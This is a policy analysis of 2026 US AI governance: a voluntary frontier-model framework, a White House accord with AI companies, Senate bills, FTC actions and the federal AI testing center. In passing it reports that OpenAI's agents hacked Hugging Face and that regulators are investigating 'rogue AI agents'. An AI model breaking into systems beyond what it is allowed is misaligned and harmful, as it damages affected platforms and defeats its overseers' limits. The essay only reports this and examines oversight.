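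Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Biological and chemical risks don't affect which models qualify.

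No penalty enforces any of this. Section 3 rules out reading its provisions as authority for a licensing requirement, and section 5 creates no rights enforceable in court. The administration finished the framework in August and decided not to publish it, though the companies at a White House meeting had agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Much of the industry therefore still did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups urged Trump to release the framework. The secrecy also weakens Cruz's argument about incumbents, because the companies at the meeting knew terms that their smaller competitors did not.

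The government has other ways to press a company. In June the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. A developer that saw this may not feel free to decline a voluntary review. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien in an interview that the order was a step in the right direction, but warned that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic. Republicans who reject licensing as government overreach have accepted an arrangement that may restrain officials less than a licensing law, which could at least require published criteria and allow companies to appeal.

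The administration also considered a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that sets and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government agency's supervision. Officials circulated a draft executive order to create one for companies that build the most advanced models, but by August the effort had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine stockbrokers or expel them from the business. It has that power because a statute requires most brokers to join and has the Securities and Exchange Commission supervise it. An executive order alone could not make AI companies join an equivalent body, so they could leave whenever its rules became inconvenient.

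On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. The signers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) lists its four layers of checks:

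- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into systems it should not.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

Large companies have their finances checked in a similar way, and the outside auditor could catch problems that staff miss or would rather not report. But financial auditors work under laws that punish false accounts, whereas a company that signs the accord and skips an audit breaks no law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". When a reporter asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call.

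Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat and co-sponsor of Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of profit. A stock market listing does tempt companies to put profit first, but it also makes false statements riskier, because investors can sue a company that misleads them about its safety checks. The FTC could also treat a broken public promise as deceiving consumers. Both remedies depend on what a company tells the public, and the second also depends on the FTC, which the president now controls.

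Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety but named no members, The Straits Times reported. Without a statute, such a board could advise him but would have no power of its own to fine a company. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", according to Basu.

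### Republicans who wanted more

Some Republicans had asked for binding oversight years earlier. At the 2023 hearing where Altman proposed licensing, Lindsey Graham of South Carolina agreed that AI needed an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress". That July he and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which would have created a bipartisan independent commission to regulate large online platforms on competition, privacy and national security. The biggest platforms would have needed a license, which the government could revoke for repeated serious misconduct. The bill was about technology companies in general rather than AI models, but its commission would have closely resembled the traditional independent agencies.

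Graham and Warren argued that Congress was too slow and knew too little to deal with each abuse by passing a new law. In 2023, Cruz also said that Congress knew too little, but he concluded that it should hold back. Graham's case for an agency is more persuasive where technology changes quickly, because when Congress holds back, the companies make the decisions. But it requires trust in the agency, which many Republicans lack.

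Josh Hawley of Missouri shared that distrust. At the same 2023 hearing, he said that agencies usually end up captured by the industries they regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Yet four months later, he and Richard Blumenthal published a framework that included an "independent oversight body" to license developers of advanced general-purpose models. The body could have audited companies, and its staff would have followed conflict-of-interest rules, which partly addressed Hawley's worry about capture. The framework also included the right to sue, his preferred remedy.

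In September 2025 the same two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would give the authority to the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part in the department's testing program before releasing them or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would test for dangers such as loss of control over a model or its use as a weapon, and then propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The president can fire the secretary of energy at will, so the program would not be independent of the White House.

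Hawley was still arguing for mandatory testing before release, on national security grounds, in a Washington Post op-ed on the day of the September accord. He switched from proposing an independent body to proposing a department nine months before *Slaughter*, so the ruling cannot explain the change. His later bill is easier to carry out as written because it does not rely on a removal protection that a court would strike down.

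Obernolte has been less willing to create new powers. In 2024 he sponsored a bill to make a center for AI testing and voluntary standards a permanent part of the Commerce Department, while regulators such as the FDA kept responsibility for their own fields. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft Great American AI Act. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) places it among several competing plans for a federal framework that month. Obernolte's approach leaves authority with existing agencies, which would suit Republicans who want national rules without a new commission. However, a testing center that relies on voluntary standards could not stop the release of a model.

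### Prospects in the next Congress

Senate Democrats are debating how to set up guardrails for AI quickly once a new Congress takes office in January 2027, and one senator has proposed a select committee, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Such a committee could bring together a subject now split among several committees, though the Senate would have to decide whether it could write bills or only investigate. Wheatley's *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (2026) reported in November that members of both parties had also formed a caucus to work on safety legislation.

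Democrats cannot pass a law alone, because most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster and Trump can veto any that pass. Republican conditions will therefore shape any bill, and the main one is preemption of state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The draft would give Democrats binding federal rules and Republicans relief for companies from differing state laws, which each side has failed to get separately.

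In the fall, Cruz and Klobuchar both said their talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the November election and January. In October, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on his committee, published her own principles, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Tillis, who had cast the lone vote for the moratorium, suggested that industry work out rules it could accept and "some sort of a certification".

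Mandatory testing run by an existing department looks like the most plausible compromise, since Warner and Hawley have both proposed it. It would still have to satisfy Cruz, who objected to giving the Commerce Department so much authority, and Republicans who do not want Congress to override their states. An independent commission of the kind Graham proposed in 2023 is much less likely to succeed. Republicans who dislike regulators would oppose it, and Democrats would be creating powers that Trump could direct for the rest of his term.

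## What White House control has meant for AI oversight

If Congress gives AI testing to an existing department, the president will control the testers from the first day. The records of two federal bodies suggest what to expect. The FTC had removal protection until Trump and the Supreme Court took it away, and the small Commerce Department center that tests AI models never had any.

Ferguson expects presidential control to make agencies answer to voters, while his critics expect presidents to use the agencies for political ends. The record cannot fully settle this disagreement, because presidents have long chosen the FTC's chair. The law firm Weil notes that the agency's priorities shifted with the party in the White House well before *Trump v. Slaughter*. A commission with a Republican majority might have made many of the same decisions without White House instructions. The best evidence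 comes from cases where the White House gave instructions and the agency's leaders had already stated their own views.

### The Rytr reversal

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 required the FTC to check that investigations begun under Biden did not rest on legal theories that would "unduly burden AI innovation". The agency also had to review "all FTC final orders, consent decrees, and injunctions" and try to change or cancel any that imposed such a burden, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

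The first order the FTC set aside was a settlement with Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. In September 2024, while Lina Khan was chair, the FTC announced cases against Rytr and four other companies as part of Operation AI Comply, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The FTC alleged that Rytr's feature for writing testimonials and reviews could turn a few words into a detailed review, with specifics the subscriber had never supplied, and that some subscribers had generated thousands of reviews. The settlement order barred Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews.

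Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, voted against the settlement. The FTC can call a practice unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson argued that the case punished a developer for what customers might do with a tool with many uses, and could discourage innovation.

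On December 22, 2025, Ferguson and Mark Meador, the FTC's two remaining members, set the order aside, as Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reported. They said that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation, and that the order burdened AI innovation without benefiting consumers, contrary to the Action Plan. Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

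This is weak evidence of White House pressure. Ferguson had reached his view of the case before Trump won the election. He also had a reasonable legal argument, although a feature built to write testimonials is harder to defend as general-purpose than the rest of the product. The president's influence is clearer in the second reason. The law firm Alston & Bird explains that the FTC's rules let it reopen an order when the public interest warrants it. Ferguson and Meador used the president's plan, which is not a law, to help decide what the public interest was.

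The firings also mattered because Slaughter and Bedoya, who had both voted for the original order, could have tied the vote at two to two. Trump would then have needed the Senate to confirm a fifth commissioner to break the tie. The two could also have published a dissent defending the order.

The Action Plan's instruction about investigations is harder to judge, because the FTC usually keeps investigations confidential. At a Senate hearing reported by Tech Policy Press, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked Ferguson whether White House officials had asked him to take up or turn away cases. Ferguson said no. He later said he had discussed policy questions facing the FTC with White House advisers, and declined to comment on any discussions with Trump. His denial may well be true, but the commission no longer has a Democratic member who could check it against the files.

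### The order on state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump responded to the Senate's refusal to suspend state AI laws by signing Executive Order 14365. Among other things, the order assigned tasks to the FCC and the FTC.

The order directed the chairman of the FCC to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The timetable depended on the Commerce Department first identifying the state laws it considered too burdensome. The FCC was still free, at least on paper, to decide against a standard or to conclude that it lacked the authority to adopt one, since the laws it enforces are about broadcasting and telecommunications.

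The FTC had less freedom. Trump's order gave the agency 90 days to publish a policy statement that "must explain the circumstances" in which the FTC Act preempts state laws that require changes to "the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Moriarty, 2026). The order assumed that the act preempts such laws in some circumstances. Whether it ever does was the main legal question, and a lawyer might have concluded that it does not.

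Trump signed the order three days after the justices heard argument in *Slaughter*, while *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law. He was already treating the FTC as part of his administration, as he had in Executive Order 14215. But his instruction was public, so anyone who dislikes the resulting policy knows to blame him, which is the kind of accountability Ferguson wants.

### The AI accuracy statement

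The FTC missed the deadline by more than three months. It published a nine-page proposal on July 1, 2026, two days after the ruling in *Slaughter*.

The legal theory rests on section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive business practices. The FTC argues that AI companies have led consumers to believe their systems "aim to produce the best output possible" within technical and financial limits, so a company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal deceives them. The law firm Spencer Fane lists the FTC's examples, which include adjusting factual answers to fit an ideology, building in "equity" goals and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. Hallucinations, the false answers that models give because of technical limitations, are not deceptive by themselves. But a company could break the law by misrepresenting how often they happen, according to the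 law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

Part of this is uncontroversial. In a joint comment, State Attorneys General (2026) agreed that consumers rely on what AI companies say in public. Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, agreed that AI products are not exempt from section 5. If a company advertised a neutral shopping assistant but secretly trained it to recommend a sponsor's products, the FTC would have a good case regardless of its commissioners' politics.

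The argument about state law is much weaker. When the FTC (2026) announced the proposal, it attacked Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it said "appears to coerce companies" into altering their models' output to serve the state's ideological objectives. The original act banned "algorithmic discrimination", but Colorado had already repealed those rules, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The FTC's draft targets the revised act that replaced them. In the draft, the FTC argues that complying with a state law does not excuse deception, and that federal law overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers.

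The FTC Act does not expressly override state law, as the commission has acknowledged, according to *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026). The argument for preemption therefore depends on a conflict between the Act and the state law. But the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concedes that a company may avoid deceiving users by truthfully telling them that its model has other priorities. Unless a state forbids that disclosure, a company could obey both laws by changing its outputs to satisfy Colorado and disclosing the change to satisfy the FTC. The FTC could still argue that the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose, but a ban on deception is meant to ensure honest dealing, which disclosure serves.

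A policy statement does not bind courts, so judges need not accept the FTC's view of whether the FTC Act overrides a state law. The statement would mainly affect companies, which might hesitate to follow a state law if the FTC could sue them for how they complied.

Critics from different political camps objected to the proposal. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shares the administration's dislike of the "patchwork" of state laws and wants Congress to replace it with a national framework. But in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer warned against "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government. They wanted the FTC to focus narrowly on state laws that interfere with interstate commerce, and not to judge whether an undisclosed ideology has distorted a model's answers.

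The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, wrote that "the government may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". The FTC could reply that it would judge only whether a company had disclosed its aims, not whether the model's answers were true. That reply works for the shopping assistant, where a secret payment proves the hidden aim. It works less well for a chatbot's answers about race or sex, because the FTC would have to decide what the accurate answer was to show that a company had steered the model away from it. A Democratic president could later use the same theory against a company whose model played down climate change.

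The FTC stopped taking comments on July 31. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the proposal as still in consultation.

The proposed accuracy statement is the clearest example of political direction in the FTC's AI work under Trump. The White House chose the subject and much of the conclusion, and Ferguson said that public comments would help the FTC write a final policy that "advances President Donald Trump's goal" of American dominance in AI. A Republican commission might have produced something similar by itself, since in February 2025 Ferguson had opened an inquiry into what he called tech censorship. But Trump's order explains the statement better than Ferguson's record does. In his Rytr dissent, Ferguson objected to stretching section 5 to cover a new technology, and the statement stretches it quite far by treating general marketing as a promise of political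 neutrality. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because deception and unfairness have different legal tests.

### The FTC's cases and inquiries against AI companies

The FTC has continued to police AI companies despite the Rytr reversal and the accuracy statement. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was 53% accurate on ordinary text. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to hand over information about how their companion chatbots affect children. Ferguson said the resulting study could give lawmakers better evidence than anecdotes and would inform the FTC's enforcement (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*).

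In April 2026 Ferguson told lawmakers that the FTC would pursue deceptive claims about AI and fraud committed with it, but should not become an overall regulator for the technology, according to Koenig's *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reported that in August he said competition among developers of large language models looked healthy, but he worried more that monopolies in chips, energy or construction could squeeze them.

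His tone hardened in September, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At a Reuters event on September 25, he said a company could not blame its agents for what they did. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He still preferred existing law to new legislation, and warned against listening only to the established companies on how to regulate them. That month he also doubted the sincerity of AI companies that asked for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

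On September 30, the day after Trump and the AI companies signed their voluntary accord, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had examined security incidents for OpenAI and Anthropic. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* called the investigation the first official American enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long, about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also plans to make executives testify, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

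This counts against the simplest version of the critics' warning, that a president who controls the FTC will use it to protect friendly companies. About two weeks after Trump praised the companies' leaders, the FTC was demanding documents from two of the companies. Republicans could say that the system worked as Ferguson promised. The public became alarmed about AI agents, the administration took a harder line, and the FTC, which answers to the president, followed.

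But the timing does not quite fit that account. The FTC opened the investigation in the summer, and the official said Ferguson had been worried about the companies even before the Hugging Face attack. The FTC may have started on its own initiative, as an independent commission could have done. A group of state attorneys general, who do not answer to Trump, also sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, accusing it of misleading users about the safety of its chatbot.

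Another problem is that Ferguson helps run the president's AI policy while deciding whether to sue the companies subject to it. He co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up to work on AI ("super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI). A week before the FTC's demands, the group told the whole industry to report and fix incidents immediately, in response to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems.

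Presidential control of the FTC can make a justified case look political, and a company's lawyers will use that. If the FTC sued Anthropic, for example, the company could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation, since the administration had already forced it to withdraw two models in June. If the FTC sued only Anthropic and not OpenAI, critics would suspect a favor to OpenAI. Both suspicions could be wrong, because Anthropic might have the worse record. But Ferguson, who has called his agency the "Trump-Vance FTC", would have trouble dispelling them.

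The FTC has good reason to want METR's evidence, since few outsiders know more about the incidents. But if METR and other evaluators expect subpoenas, they may become more careful about what they write down, which would weaken the outside checks in the September accord.

### The center that tests AI models

The Commerce Department's AI testing center began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It never had removal protection, so neither Executive Order 14215 nor *Slaughter* changed its legal position. But it shows what can happen to an AI testing body under full presidential control, which Hawley and Warner have both proposed for mandatory testing.

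In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that, according to two former officials, the White House had recently asked staff at the US center for AI safety to report informally to one of its offices (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The administration had hired a director for the center in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has filled in since. The center had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

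Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry, which the administration has largely trusted to police itself. Others think staff who work closely with the White House will have more influence, and perhaps more funding. This is plausible, since an obscure office with no permanent leader can easily lose budget fights, and $10 million is very little for testing systems that companies spend billions to build. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked for the center to have more money and support.

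The known facts fit both readings. A center that loses two directors in a year might stop publishing because nobody is there to approve the reports, or it might withhold results about hacking or biological weapons for good security reasons. The two former officials spoke anonymously, and the Associated Press did not report that anyone had altered a finding. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center and instead pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

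The informal reporting is a problem under either interpretation because it obscures who is responsible, which presidential control is supposed to make clear. The center formally answers to the commerce secretary, but if a White House office decides what it tests or publishes, the secretary may be blamed for that office's decision. When Trump wanted the FTC to write about state AI laws, he signed a public order. He could sign a similar one naming the office in charge of the center and describing its powers. If the aim is to make the center more prominent, the administration would also have good reason to appoint a permanent director, ask Congress for a larger budget and have the center start publishing again.

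Congress can require an agency to publish its findings even if the president controls it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which the Associated Press used as a comparison, crash-tests cars and publishes the results, though the president can fire its head at any time. Congress has required its parent, the Transportation Department, to give the public information about how well cars protect people in a crash. Congress could impose a similar duty on CAISSI, with an exception for details that would help someone carry out an attack. The president could still fire a director over an unwelcome result, but the next director would have the same legal duty to publish it.
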